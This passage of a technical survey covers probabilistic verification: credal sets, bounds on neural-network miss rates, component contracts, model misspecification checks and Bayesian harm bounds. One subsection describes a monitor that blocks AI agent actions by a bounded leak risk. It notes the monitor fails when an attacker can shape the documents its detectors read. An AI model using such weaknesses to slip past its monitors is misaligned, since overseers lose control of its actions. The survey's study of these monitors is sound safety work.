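Renaming the variable to y changes nothing, because y still refers to the unknown "a". The five-step argument therefore fails, and green and blue stay equally likely. If the second branch used `unknown("b")`, the two unknowns could differ, and the larger credal set would be correct.

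A program now denotes a function that takes a value for each named unknown and returns an ordinary distribution. Mixing these distributions in every possible proportion gives the credal set. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than those of the standard monad. They also prove that the names are necessary, because adding any further equations between programs would either merge different credal sets or break the rules for combining programs. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) gives a complete set of rewriting rules for a version of this language drawn as diagrams, and shows how to add conditioning.

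Using one name in two cases assumes that the same unknown fact settles both. Like independence, this is an assumption about the world. If the robot has two sensors of the same make, using one name for both assumes that they are good or bad together. An engineer who isn't sure should use separate names, which can widen the bounds but can't make them unsound. Likewise, if a person reacts to the robot's coin, the person's choice needs a separate name for each result.

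### An unknown coin in a decision diagram

The 2026 paper implements this theory as a small language inside Haskell, a general-purpose programming language. Haskell's type checker tracks the names and rejects a program that draws the same name twice along a single path, because the programmer might mean either the same value or a new one. The language then compiles the program to a decision diagram, as Dice does, but an unknown coin becomes a variable whose weight can be any value between 0 and 1.

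An unknown choice between two ordinary coins gives a coin whose probability lies in an interval. For example, a robot might be two moves from its goal, with each move succeeding with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Setting each move's probability to its lowest or highest value gives four cases, in which the probability of reaching the goal is 0.36, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.81. The probability of reaching the goal therefore lies between 0.36 and 0.81.

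This method, called enumeration, is exact because the probability of an event is linear in each free weight when the others are fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur with every free weight at 0 or 1. With k free weights, there are 2^k such settings to check. If each of the 34 rounds in the collision robot's capped loop had its own free weight, there would be about 17 billion settings. Computing the tightest bounds is #P-hard in general, so no method is likely to avoid this growth in every case.

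Gradient search starts with every free weight at 0.5, computes the slope of the probability, and adjusts the weights step by step. It is much faster but can stop at the wrong setting. Suppose three unknowns determine a failure probability of 0.03 if all are false, 0.02 if one is true, 0 if two are true and 0.04 if all are true. From the starting point, the slope leads towards all false, so the search returns 0.03 instead of the maximum, 0.04. A search for the worst case can therefore understate the danger, so its result is not a sound upper bound. In a test on urns with increasing numbers of colours, Liell-Cock and Staton found that their search stayed accurate only up to nine colours (seven unknowns).

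Interval arithmetic replaces each free weight with the interval from 0 to 1 and goes through the diagram once. Its bounds are sound but may be very loose, because it doesn't account for an unknown's two weights adding to 1. If an unknown selects a failure probability of either 0.02 or 0.03, the method adds them and gives an upper bound of 0.05. It can also lose the connection between outcomes. In the shared-name program, with scores of 0 for red, 10 for green and −10 for blue, the expected score is exactly 0, but the method gives a range from −5 to 5.

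These errors accumulate in a loop. If each round of the collision robot's shift has its own unknown, the upper bound is 0.0125 after one round and 0.064 after three, and it exceeds 1 in the ninth round. A result below 0.025 would still have proved the claim, and the method takes little computation, so it is worth trying first.

### Conditioning a set

The language conditions a credal set by applying Bayes' rule separately for each setting of the unknowns. It discards settings that give the data probability zero and reports the range of the remaining answers. For the robot with unknown q, the prior probability of an obstacle is between 0.05 and 0.2. If the sensor reports nothing, the range narrows to between 0.0027 and 0.0126. If it reports an obstacle, the range becomes 0.71 to 0.92, which is wider than the prior range.

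In some cases every possible observation widens the range. Suppose we toss a fair coin and an unknown coin, and learn only that they landed the same way. If the unknown coin always lands heads, the fair coin must have landed heads, and likewise for tails. The probability of heads on the fair coin therefore goes from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0 and 1. Learning that the coins landed differently has the same effect. A claim proven before the robot starts work may then fail whichever reading it gets, even though nothing has gone wrong.

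Conditioning also prevents a tool from finding the worst case one branch at a time. In Gürtler and Kaminski's example, a program flips a fair coin. On heads, it fails with probability 0.75. On tails, an adversary picks one of two options. With the first, a run agrees with the data with probability 0.5 and, independently, fails with probability 0.5. With the second, both probabilities are 0.05. The first option looks worse on the tails branch alone, and it gives an overall failure probability of 2/3. But the second gives about 0.716, because most of its tails runs disagree with the data, so the heads runs, which fail more often, dominate the posterior.

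noDice therefore turns the whole decision diagram into a Markov decision process and searches for the worst choices in all of it at once. Compared with Storm, the model checker that Caesar can also use, it did better on programs with many variables. On a logic puzzle with 40 variables it took about 20 seconds, however many of the variables were nondeterministic, while Storm had not finished after 20 minutes. On the largest version of a contract-signing protocol, noDice took almost four minutes and Storm a third of a second. Since noDice computes these probabilities to an accuracy of one in a million, it could not by itself settle a claim about much rarer failures.

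### Loops, continuous values and data

Both new languages handle only programs with finitely many choices. An unbounded loop can contain infinitely many unknowns, so its credal set may have infinitely many corners, a case the theory of named unknowns does not yet cover. McIver and Morgan's expectation transformers can handle loops with demonic choices. A guessed upper bound for the robot is valid if one more round, with the worst q, does not increase it. However, Gürtler and Kaminski cite a 2018 result by Federico Olmedo and colleagues that such rules, which work through a program piece by piece, cannot handle nondeterminism and conditioning together. A model checker can combine loops, open choices and conditioning if the model has finitely many states.

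Neither language has continuous distributions, so a distance or a speed has to be divided into intervals first.

The largest gap is learning the unknowns from data. Suppose the robot's log covers 1,000 rounds and shows obstacles in 100 of them. This log is about 10^16 times less likely if the obstacle probability is 0.2 than if it is 0.1. But the log is still possible at 0.2, so conditioning on it separately for each setting never rules 0.2 out, and the range for the next round is still 0.05 to 0.2. In Liell-Cock and Staton's 2024 paper, each unknown can be drawn only once, which excludes this kind of learning. The paper lists statistical inference with imprecise probability as an open question.

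An engineer can instead estimate q outside the program. The log gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.117 on q, and therefore a collision probability of up to 0.029. If obstacles kept appearing in 10% of rounds, the log would have to cover about 60,000 rounds to lower the upper limit to 0.102. Even then, the claim of 0.025 would hold only with 95% confidence.

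## Neural networks inside the program

So far a single number, a miss rate of 0.05, has represented the robot's sensor. A real robot might have a camera and a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that training fits to labelled images. Suppose the engineer knows only that this detector misses between 2% and 8% of obstacles. The collision probability at miss rate m is 0.1m / (0.2 + 0.08m), which rises from 0.0099 at m = 0.02 to 0.0388 at m = 0.08. The claimed limit of 0.025 holds only if m is at most about 0.051, so the engineer has to narrow the range of m to show that the claim is true.

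### What the network is for

How a poor network affects a proof depends on the network's role in the program. If the network is part of the model, as the detector is here, an error in it changes what the verifier proves. The model can include an exact copy of the robot's detector, but a network that predicts how pedestrians move can only approximate real pedestrians, so a proof that relies on it applies only to simulated ones.

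A network can also propose guesses for an inference algorithm, as in Pyro. A poor guess makes inference slower or less accurate, but it doesn't change the posterior that the program defines. A poor guess also can't make a sound method return a false bound, because the checker rejects invalid certificates.

In DeepProbLog and Scallop, languages that combine neural networks with logical rules, a network supplies the probabilities of basic facts, such as "this image contains a red light". The rules are then used to compute the probability of a conclusion. The network's probabilities may not match real frequencies. If it assigns a probability of 0.03 to an obstacle being present in each of 1,000 images, about 30 should contain one, but 100 might actually contain one. Exact inference carries this error into the conclusion's probability.

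### Why the weights do not determine the miss rate

A very small detector shows the difficulty. Its only input is x, the contrast between an obstacle and the background, on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

a = max(0, 2x − 0.4)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

score = a − b

and reports an obstacle if the score is positive. (Replacing negative numbers with zero is a common step in neural networks, known as ReLU.) This detector misses an obstacle exactly when x is at most 0.2.

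The weights don't determine how many obstacles have so little contrast. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the miss rate is 0.2 and the robot's collision probability is about 0.093. If high contrast is more common, with density 2x, the miss rate is 0.04 and the collision probability is 0.0197. The same detector meets the limit at one site and fails badly at another. The images in which a real network misses obstacles are much harder to describe, but its miss rate also depends on the site. A range such as 0.02 to 0.08 has to come from the network together with a distribution over images, or from tests on images like those the robot will see.

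### Interval propagation

Interval propagation runs a network on ranges of inputs, as GuBPI does with a program. For obstacles with x between 0.5 and 1, a is between 0.6 and 1.6 and b is between 0 and 1, so the method puts the score between −0.4 and 1.6. That range is too wide to show whether the detector reports them. The true score is always 0.6 because a and b rise together, but the method lets them vary independently. If the range of x is split at 0.75, the method puts the score between 0.1 and 1.1 on each half, which proves that the detector reports every obstacle with x between 0.5 and 1.

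An image has too many pixels for verifiers to cover all possible images this way, so they usually prove local robustness instead. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the classification stays the same when every pixel is allowed to change by up to a small amount ε. These proofs don't cover an image that differs by more than ε from all the tested ones, so even a network that is robust on every test image has no proven miss rate.

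### Bounding the miss rate

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) combines interval methods with a stated input distribution. The algorithm splits the input space into boxes and tries to prove, for each box, that the network is either always right or always wrong there. It splits the undecided boxes further, starting with the most probable. The probabilities of the boxes then give lower and upper bounds on the error rate, as in GuBPI.

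A few splits show that the small detector misses everything up to x = 0.1875 and reports everything above 0.21875. Under the density 2x, the miss rate is therefore between 0.0352 and 0.0479. The upper limit gives a collision probability of at most 0.0235, which proves the robot's claim without sampling error.

Boetius and colleagues report that their algorithm took an average of 21 seconds on a test involving ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. The problem their algorithm solves is #P-hard in general. It doesn't account for rounding errors, though they say it could.

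The larger obstacle is the input distribution, because the method requires a formula for the probability that an input falls in any given box. Such formulas exist for many distributions over a few measured quantities, but not for photographs of a warehouse. For correlated Gaussian inputs, the researchers start from independent Gaussians and add a linear transformation before the network. An engineer could add an image generator before the detector and bound the error rate on generated images. But the generator would be part of the model, and the proof would depend on how closely its images resemble real ones.

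### Adding logical rules

In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) extend local robustness to systems like DeepProbLog. They compile the logical rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, much as Dice compiles a program into a decision diagram. They then attach the circuit to the networks' outputs, so a standard network verifier can propagate intervals from the pixels to the final probability.

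Their driving example has two networks that look at the same image. One gives the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule requires the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. Suppose the networks give 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. The circuit treats the red light and the car in front as independent, so the probability of obeying the rule is

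0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.724

Suppose small changes to the image can move the probability of a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, of a car in front between 0.7 and 0.9, and of braking between 0.6 and 0.8. Interval propagation gives a lower limit of 0.606. The true minimum is 0.612, because a low probability of braking always comes with a high probability of accelerating. The researchers count an image as robust if the lower limit is above 0.5.

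Finding the exact limits through the circuit can require checking every combination of the network's highest and lowest outputs, and the number of combinations grows exponentially, as it does with named unknowns. Manginas and colleagues compared this exact calculation with the faster method on a task that adds up handwritten digits, using a network with two convolutional and two linear layers. With five digits and pixel changes of up to 0.001, the faster method proved 76.7% of the sums robust, compared with 78.3% for the exact calculation. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact calculation did not finish a single five-digit sum in 72 hours. Marabou, a solver that analyses networks exactly, took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

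For driving, they used two six-layer networks and colour images of 240 by 320 pixels. Each image took about 0.09 seconds. The share of images that the method proved robust fell quickly as the permitted change grew:

| Largest change to any pixel | Images proven robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The networks may well be more robust than this, since the method can fail to prove a true statement. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, all the changes in the table are smaller than the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, which is about 0.004. The method is impressively fast, but its proofs cover less variation than a slight change in the light would cause. The researchers expect that training networks to be easy to verify would let the proofs cover much larger changes.

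The rule also compares the two networks only with each other. Suppose the car is at a red light, but the first network gives a red light and a car in front a probability of 0.01 each, and the second gives accelerating a probability of 0.99. The circuit calculates a 98% probability that the car obeys the rule. A provably robust system can therefore still drive through the light if both networks make the same mistake.

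### Networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights. It is itself a probabilistic program that draws the weights from a prior, conditions on the training data and then runs the network. Its local robustness is the probability that the weights give a safe output for every input in a small region.

To bound this probability from below, a verifier can draw a set of weights from the posterior, put a box around it, and propagate intervals for the weights and inputs together through the network. If this shows that every network in the box is safe, the box's posterior probability counts towards the bound. The main difficulty is that a high-dimensional box contains very little probability. For 10,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends three standard deviations on either side of each mean has a probability of about two in a trillion. It would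 have to extend about four standard deviations to contain half the distribution.

Earlier work used boxes of a fixed size. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) enlarges each box until the proof fails. A second version of the method enlarges the box most in directions that the network's gradient suggests are safe. The paper illustrates the idea with a network that has two weights, each with a standard normal distribution. The output is safe unless both weights are positive and their product exceeds 1. A box in which both weights lie between 0 and 1 is safe and has a probability of 0.117. Widening it by 0.5 on every side allows a product of 2.25, so the proof fails. Extending it only towards lower values keeps it safe and raises the probability to almost 0.71.

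Batten and colleagues report bounds up to 40% tighter than those of earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR10, two standard small-image datasets. The bounds are sound for the distribution over weights given to the verifier, but they may not hold for the exact posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of such a network, so in practice the verifier usually receives an uncertified estimate from variational inference or Markov chain Monte Carlo.

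### Contracts for components

An engineer can avoid analysing the weights by giving the detector a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. For the robot, the contract might guarantee a miss rate of at most 5.1%, assuming the images come from the same distribution as the test images. The proof about the shift then needs only the contract. If the true miss rate is 4%, testing the detector on roughly 1,100 labelled images of obstacles gives an even chance of establishing the guarantee at 95% confidence. The safety claim then also holds at 95% confidence, even though the rest of the argument is a proof.

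*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts of this kind for systems in Scenic environments. Evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations with a Clopper–Pearson limit, a proof in Lean, or an outside assumption with a stated probability and confidence. If one contract holds with probability at least 0.96 and another with probability at least 0.99, both hold with probability at least 0.95, whatever the correlation between their failures. The tool multiplies the two confidence levels, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent.

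One case study is a car with automatic emergency braking. It measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The researchers assume that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate however wrong the camera is. The proof assistant Lean checks this argument. The conditions hold in 35% of the simulated scenes, so all the testing can be done on the other 65%. The second case study is a drone that has to follow a wall in the wind.

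| | Braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes that need no simulation | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound on success after 8 hours, testing the whole system | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Lower bound on success after 8 hours, with contracts | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the drone, contracts halve the permitted failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%. If no simulation failed, this is about the expected gain, because skipping 53% of the scenes lets the same budget cover about twice as many. A much larger gain would require proofs that cover nearly all scenes. The braking result still allows failure in more than 5% of cases, and it relies on the assumption that the brakes perform as specified at least 99% of the time.

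Neither case study contains a trained network. The braking system's "machine learning" camera returns the true distance plus a little Gaussian noise. The method would treat a real network as a black box to test too, but the experiments don't show how well that would work. Vin and colleagues state that the guarantees apply to the simulated system. Writing the Lean proofs for the braking example by hand took them considerable time, while Claude Code, an AI tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Their own tool generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs, so an error by the AI cannot make a false theorem pass.

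### Detectors that guard software agents

Contracts also matter for AI agents that run commands and send files. Before an agent performs an action, the monitor from Solko-Breslin and colleagues computes their upper bound on the probability that the action violates a policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

In their example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and sends the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is harmless, so the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one only if it used the worst-case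 figure.

Calculating the exact worst case requires considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The researchers therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. This relaxes the constraints, so the result can be too high but never too low. The engineer can tighten this bound by specifying that certain errors are independent or tend to occur together.

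The bound depends on the detectors' error rates. The engineer tests each detector on representative data and uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its error rate, so the final bound holds only at a stated confidence level, even though the calculation itself is sound. The researchers also assume that attackers cannot affect the error rates, for example because the detector sees only trusted inputs. This assumption is hard to meet when an attacker may have written the document that the detector is examining.

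They tested the monitor on recorded agent runs from two collections, Intercode and ATBench, with risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit, as expected, because the bound can never be lower than the exact worst case. At most 1.7% of the blocks were unnecessary, and a check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. An older sound method, Praline, took one second on Intercode and seven on ATBench.

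A simulation that assumed independence and drew each error probability at random from the detector's range caught only 60% of the violations on Intercode at the strictest limit. Using the upper end of the range instead raised this to 96%, so most of the shortfall at that limit came from how the simulation handled the ranges, not from assuming independence. Assuming independence could also exaggerate the risk. When all the files were known to be positively correlated, nearly 40% of the simulation's blocks at the same limit were unnecessary.

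These tests measure only the calculation, because the researchers generated the detectors' error ranges at random. They also left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules because computing the exact answer would have taken too long. Longer runs are a problem for the method itself. If an agent merges 20 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 1, compared with 0.64 if the files are independent. The monitor would then block the agent from sending the result, whatever the limit.

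### Learned models with a measured error

A robot in a changing environment may need to learn much more than a detector. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research vision in which an agent learns a compact model of its whole environment and keeps measuring how much the model differs from the real one. A verifier checks the agent's behaviour in the model, and the measured error determines how well the verifier's result applies to the real environment. The case for this approach is that nobody can write a complete model of an open environment in advance, and ordinary learned models come with no indication of when to trust them.

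The robot example shows how accurate such a model would have to be. Suppose the learned model's probability for every event in any round is within ε of the true one. It predicts an average of 4.9 rounds per shift, so its collision probability for a shift is off by at most 4.9ε. If it predicts 0.0245, the claim of 0.025 is safe only if ε is at most 0.0001. Estimating a single round's collision probability to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence would take about two million logged rounds.

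The error also has to be small wherever the agent goes. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that trains in a main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. He proposes that the verifier mark such areas as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data. He acknowledges that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, neither of which holds while an agent is still learning.

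The proposal also has a language model write a small probabilistic program when the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor. A model checker such as Storm would test the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it. The parts exist, but the paper reports no experiment that combines them. The model checker could establish only what follows from the program, so further observations would be needed to show whether the program describes the corridor correctly.

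## Checking the program against the world

A proof that the robot's collision probability is at most 0.025 applies only to the program. The real robot may collide more often if the program describes it wrongly. Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its unknowns reproduces the process that generated the data. The engineer cannot detect misspecification by analysing the program alone and has to compare the program's predictions with observations.

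### A second sensor

Suppose the engineer adds a second sensor that also misses 5% of obstacles, and the robot now moves only if neither sensor reports an obstacle. The program now needs the probability j that both sensors miss the same obstacle. The earlier formula for the collision probability in a shift still applies, with j in place of the single sensor's miss rate.

If the sensors miss obstacles independently, the probability j that both miss is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the collision probability is about 0.00125. If they always fail together, the second sensor adds no protection, so j is 0.05 and the collision probability is 0.0245, about twenty times higher.

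The engineer assumes that the sensors miss obstacles independently and claims that the collision probability is at most 0.002. An exact solver would confirm this bound for the program. But if fog causes some of the misses, so that both sensors miss the same 1% of obstacles, the true collision probability is about 0.005. The claim fails once j, the probability that both sensors miss an obstacle, exceeds 0.004, which takes a correlation of only about 0.03 between their misses.

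Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the different sensors of a self-driving car, such as laser, camera and radar, could be independent of one another. That is plausible for electrical faults, but bad weather or an unusual obstacle can affect several sensors at once.

### Checks before the real data

*Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for building and testing models, and the *Bayesian Workflow book* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026) develops it with 16 case studies. The procedure starts with a prior predictive check, in which the engineer simulates data from the program before fitting it. For the robot with one sensor, a uniform prior on the miss rate implies that about one shift in five ends in a collision. Anyone who has worked with such robots would see that this prior is unreasonable.

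Priors that look harmless separately can have strong effects together. Gelman and colleagues simulate yes-or-no outcomes from a model with 15 predictors, each with a mild prior. The simulated data sets tend to be nearly all yes or nearly all no. Similarly, suppose a program models ten independent sensors, each with a uniform prior on its miss rate. Before any sensor is tested, the program gives an average probability of 1 in 1,024 that all ten miss an obstacle.

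The engineer then fits the program, first to simulated data with known answers. Simulation-based calibration, done at this stage, tests the inference but not the program's description of the world. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026) also recommends simulating from one model and fitting another. For example, the engineer could simulate logs with fog, fit the program that assumes independence, and see whether the planned checks detect the difference.

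### Checks against the log

In a posterior predictive check, the engineer simulates many new logs from the fitted program and compares them with the real one. Suppose someone has watched video of 1,000 obstacles and noted which sensors missed each of them:

| | Expected if independent | Real log | Expected if always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by sensor A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Missed by sensor B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
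| Missed by both | 2.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Collision probability | 0.00125 | 0.005 | 0.0245 |

One program has the sensors fail independently, and the other has them always fail together. Both fit each sensor's own record perfectly, but neither fits the joint misses. Fewer than one in a thousand logs simulated with the first program would contain ten or more joint misses, and the second could not produce the 80 obstacles that only one sensor missed.

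Gelman and colleagues recommend looking for "severe tests", checks likely to fail if the model would give misleading answers to the most important questions. For a safety claim, this means checking the combinations of events that lead to harm. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) relates such checks to attempts to falsify a scientific theory, and treats the prior as one more assumption that data can contradict.

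The check on joint misses depends on the video because when both sensors miss an obstacle, the robot's own log has no record of it unless the robot hits it. The engineer could try to estimate the number of unrecorded obstacles from those that only one sensor reported, but the usual calculation assumes that the sensors miss obstacles independently, which is what the check is meant to test.

The log also has to be long enough. If the sensors were independent, a log of 100 obstacles would contain two or more joint misses only about 3% of the time, so the engineer might treat two as a warning. But if the true joint miss rate were 1%, about three in four logs of that length would contain fewer than two and give no warning.

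Posterior predictive checks can be too optimistic because they use the same data for fitting and testing. Cross-validation avoids this by fitting the program to part of the data and predicting the rest. Over 200 held-out obstacles, the log score of a program with the true joint miss rate would exceed that of a program that assumes independent misses by only about 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The score could easily favour the wrong program, even though the two collision probabilities differ by a factor of four.

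The engineer should also try different priors. Suppose a log of 100 obstacles contains no joint misses. A uniform prior on j then gives a collision probability of about 0.005, while a prior centred on 0.0025 gives about 0.001. The claim of 0.002 fails with the first prior and passes with the second, so the log is not enough to settle whether the claim is true.

### Expanding the model

After a failed check, the engineer can expand the program by adding fog. Suppose fog is present in 10% of rounds, and each sensor misses 31% of obstacles in fog and 2.1% otherwise, independently within each condition. The program then reproduces both the 5% miss rate for each sensor and the 1% rate at which both miss in the log. Many other combinations of fog frequency and miss rates would also fit, so the engineer has to get the frequency of fog from weather records.

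Gelman and colleagues describe a real case of wrongly modelled dependence. Their 2016 forecast of the US presidential election failed in certain swing states, which they attribute partly to poor modelling of how votes in different states move together. In 2020 their revised model, which they had already tested on three past elections, at one point gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote. This seemed too high to them, so they fixed some bugs and increased the correlations between states, and the figure fell to 98%.

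They acknowledge that they might never have looked if the prediction had seemed reasonable. Revising the model this way uses the data twice, and the posterior does not account for the reuse. They argue that a model that has survived severe tests is often still more trustworthy than one that nobody has tested. That is a good defence of the procedure for research, but a safety claim can meet a higher standard if the engineer stops changing the program and tests it on a new log. Such a test needs a lot of data when the events are rare. Even if the true joint miss rate were 0.0025, the engineer would need about 5,000 obstacles, or 50,000 rounds, for an even chance of showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.004.

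Software can do some of this work. According to *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, a 2026 system by Kanda and colleagues uses diagnostics from the Bayesian workflow to refine programs written by a language model.

### When no candidate is true

Bayesian updating only compares the candidate programs with one another, so it can become certain of a wrong one. Suppose the engineer considers only two programs for the sensors. In one, the sensors miss obstacles independently, while in the other their misses nearly always coincide, with both missing 4.9% of obstacles and each missing a further 0.1% alone. In reality, both miss 1% and each misses a further 4% alone.

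Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that, with independent data, the posterior then settles on the candidate with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy) from the true distribution. This divergence is about 0.008 nats per obstacle for the program with independent misses, compared with 0.241 for the other program. After 100 obstacles, the data typically favour the program with independent misses by a factor of about 10 billion. The engineer is then practically certain that the collision probability is 0.00125, a quarter of the true value.

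Rare events have little influence on this outcome because each event counts in proportion to how often it happens. Suppose an accident has probability one in a million per round, and a program assigns it one in a billion. The error adds about 0.000006 nats to the program's divergence. Another program with the right accident rate but a false-alarm rate of 2.3% instead of 2% has a divergence about 35 times larger. The posterior therefore settles on the program that underestimates the accident rate by a factor of a thousand.

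One proposed remedy is to temper the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less. With a power of 0.1, the odds after 100 obstacles are only about 10 to 1 in favour of independence. The average collision probability is then 0.0033, which is still too low, and after 1,000 obstacles the odds are back to 10 billion to 1. The engineer could keep reducing the power as the log grows, but then the program would never learn more than it would from a short log.

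Gelman and colleagues prefer stacking, which chooses the weights of several models to give the best predictions in cross-validation. They point out that the marginal likelihood depends heavily on details that barely affect predictions. For example, making the priors on k well-measured unknowns ten times wider divides the marginal likelihood by about 10^k. A program can also inflate it by likelihood hacking. Stacking works perfectly for the two sensor programs given enough data, because a mixture with a weight of 0.16 on the program in which misses nearly always coincide has exactly the true miss rates. But this depends on the truth lying between the candidates, and stacking gives rare events little influence. A credal set containing both programs would give a range of 0.00125 to 0.024, which includes the true value but would not prove the claim.

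### A bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues propose judging an action by a cautious but still plausible theory, instead of by the average of all theories. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can overrule that member, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is never below the correct one. The method ignores theories that the data have made too improbable.

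One theorem applies to independent data from a fixed distribution. If we choose the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm, then from some point on, the chosen theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes, so it gives no bound at a known time.

Another result bounds the true theory's posterior probability at every time, even when the data depend on what came before. If the theory's prior probability is w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability never falls below δw. This follows because the reciprocal of the posterior probability is a supermartingale that starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ.

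The method then chooses a number α smaller than δw. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. This combined probability is at most 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. In that case, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

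If the engineer gives the true sensor rates a prior probability of 0.1 and chooses δ = 0.01, α has to be below 0.001. The bound starts at 0.024, because the program in which misses nearly always coincide is still plausible. A few dozen obstacles typically rule that program out, and the bound falls to 0.005, the true value. If the true rates were not among the candidates, the bound would fall to 0.00125. In that case w would be 0, no positive α would be small enough, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

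In a complicated environment, it is hard to ensure that the true theory has some prior weight. An engineer can include far more theories, but each then gets less weight, so α has to be smaller. Bengio and colleagues warn that some theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A smaller α makes it easier for these theories to stay in the set, and the robot might then never be allowed to move. Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories with partial explanations, so that no single theory has to model everything correctly.

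One experiment tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determined the average reward of each arm, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was too high. When the parameter α was near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it rarely blocked any arm and explosions were frequent. For large α, it also usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The 1,024 candidate theories always included the true one, so the experiment did not test what happens when the true theory is missing.

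### An error rate for each step

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simpler way to allow for an imperfect model. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. They conclude that the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

| ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
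|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If a model is right 99.9% of the time at each step, the guaranteed probability of success after 1,000 steps is only about 37%. The real probability may be much higher, since this bound counts every error as a failure and most errors are harmless. But an engineer would need a separate argument to show which errors are harmless.

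The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of an error in each round given that the model has been right so far, not just the average error rate. Suppose the model omits a cleaning machine that crosses the robot's path exactly once, at a random time, in every run of 1,000 rounds. The model is wrong with probability 0.001 in each round, but every run contains an error, so the guarantee should be 0, not the 37% that the formula gives. If the engineer knows only the average rate, the best general bound is 1 − nε, which is also 0 here.

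It is also unclear how the engineer would obtain ε, because a single observation rarely shows that a probabilistic model is wrong. The engineer could instead define ε as the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any event in the next step. The formula then holds if the model satisfies the specification with probability 1. If the model gives failure some probability, the engineer has to add that probability to the allowance for model error.

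Estimating this difference takes a lot of data. Even if every error were obvious and errors were equally likely at every step, the engineer would need about 300,000 error-free steps to support the 99% in the bottom row at 95% confidence. The estimate would also apply only to the conditions and policy under which the engineer collected the data. After seeing a proof that the two sensors rarely fail together, for example, the engineer might let the robot work in fog, where the model is wrong more often. If ε comes from an expert's judgement instead, the final percentage depends on that judgement.

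### Monitoring the assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose checking the world model while the system is running. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors test whether the model's assumptions about traffic, weather and so on still hold, and trigger a backup system if they don't. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state. The backup has a more limited specification and its own world model with weaker assumptions.

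One proposal is to let a system run for a limited time and then stop it unless the verifier approves it again. With ε = 0.001 per step, a run of ten steps has a guarantee of 99%. But the guarantee for a hundred such runs in a row is only 37%, unless the check between runs can detect that the model has become wrong.
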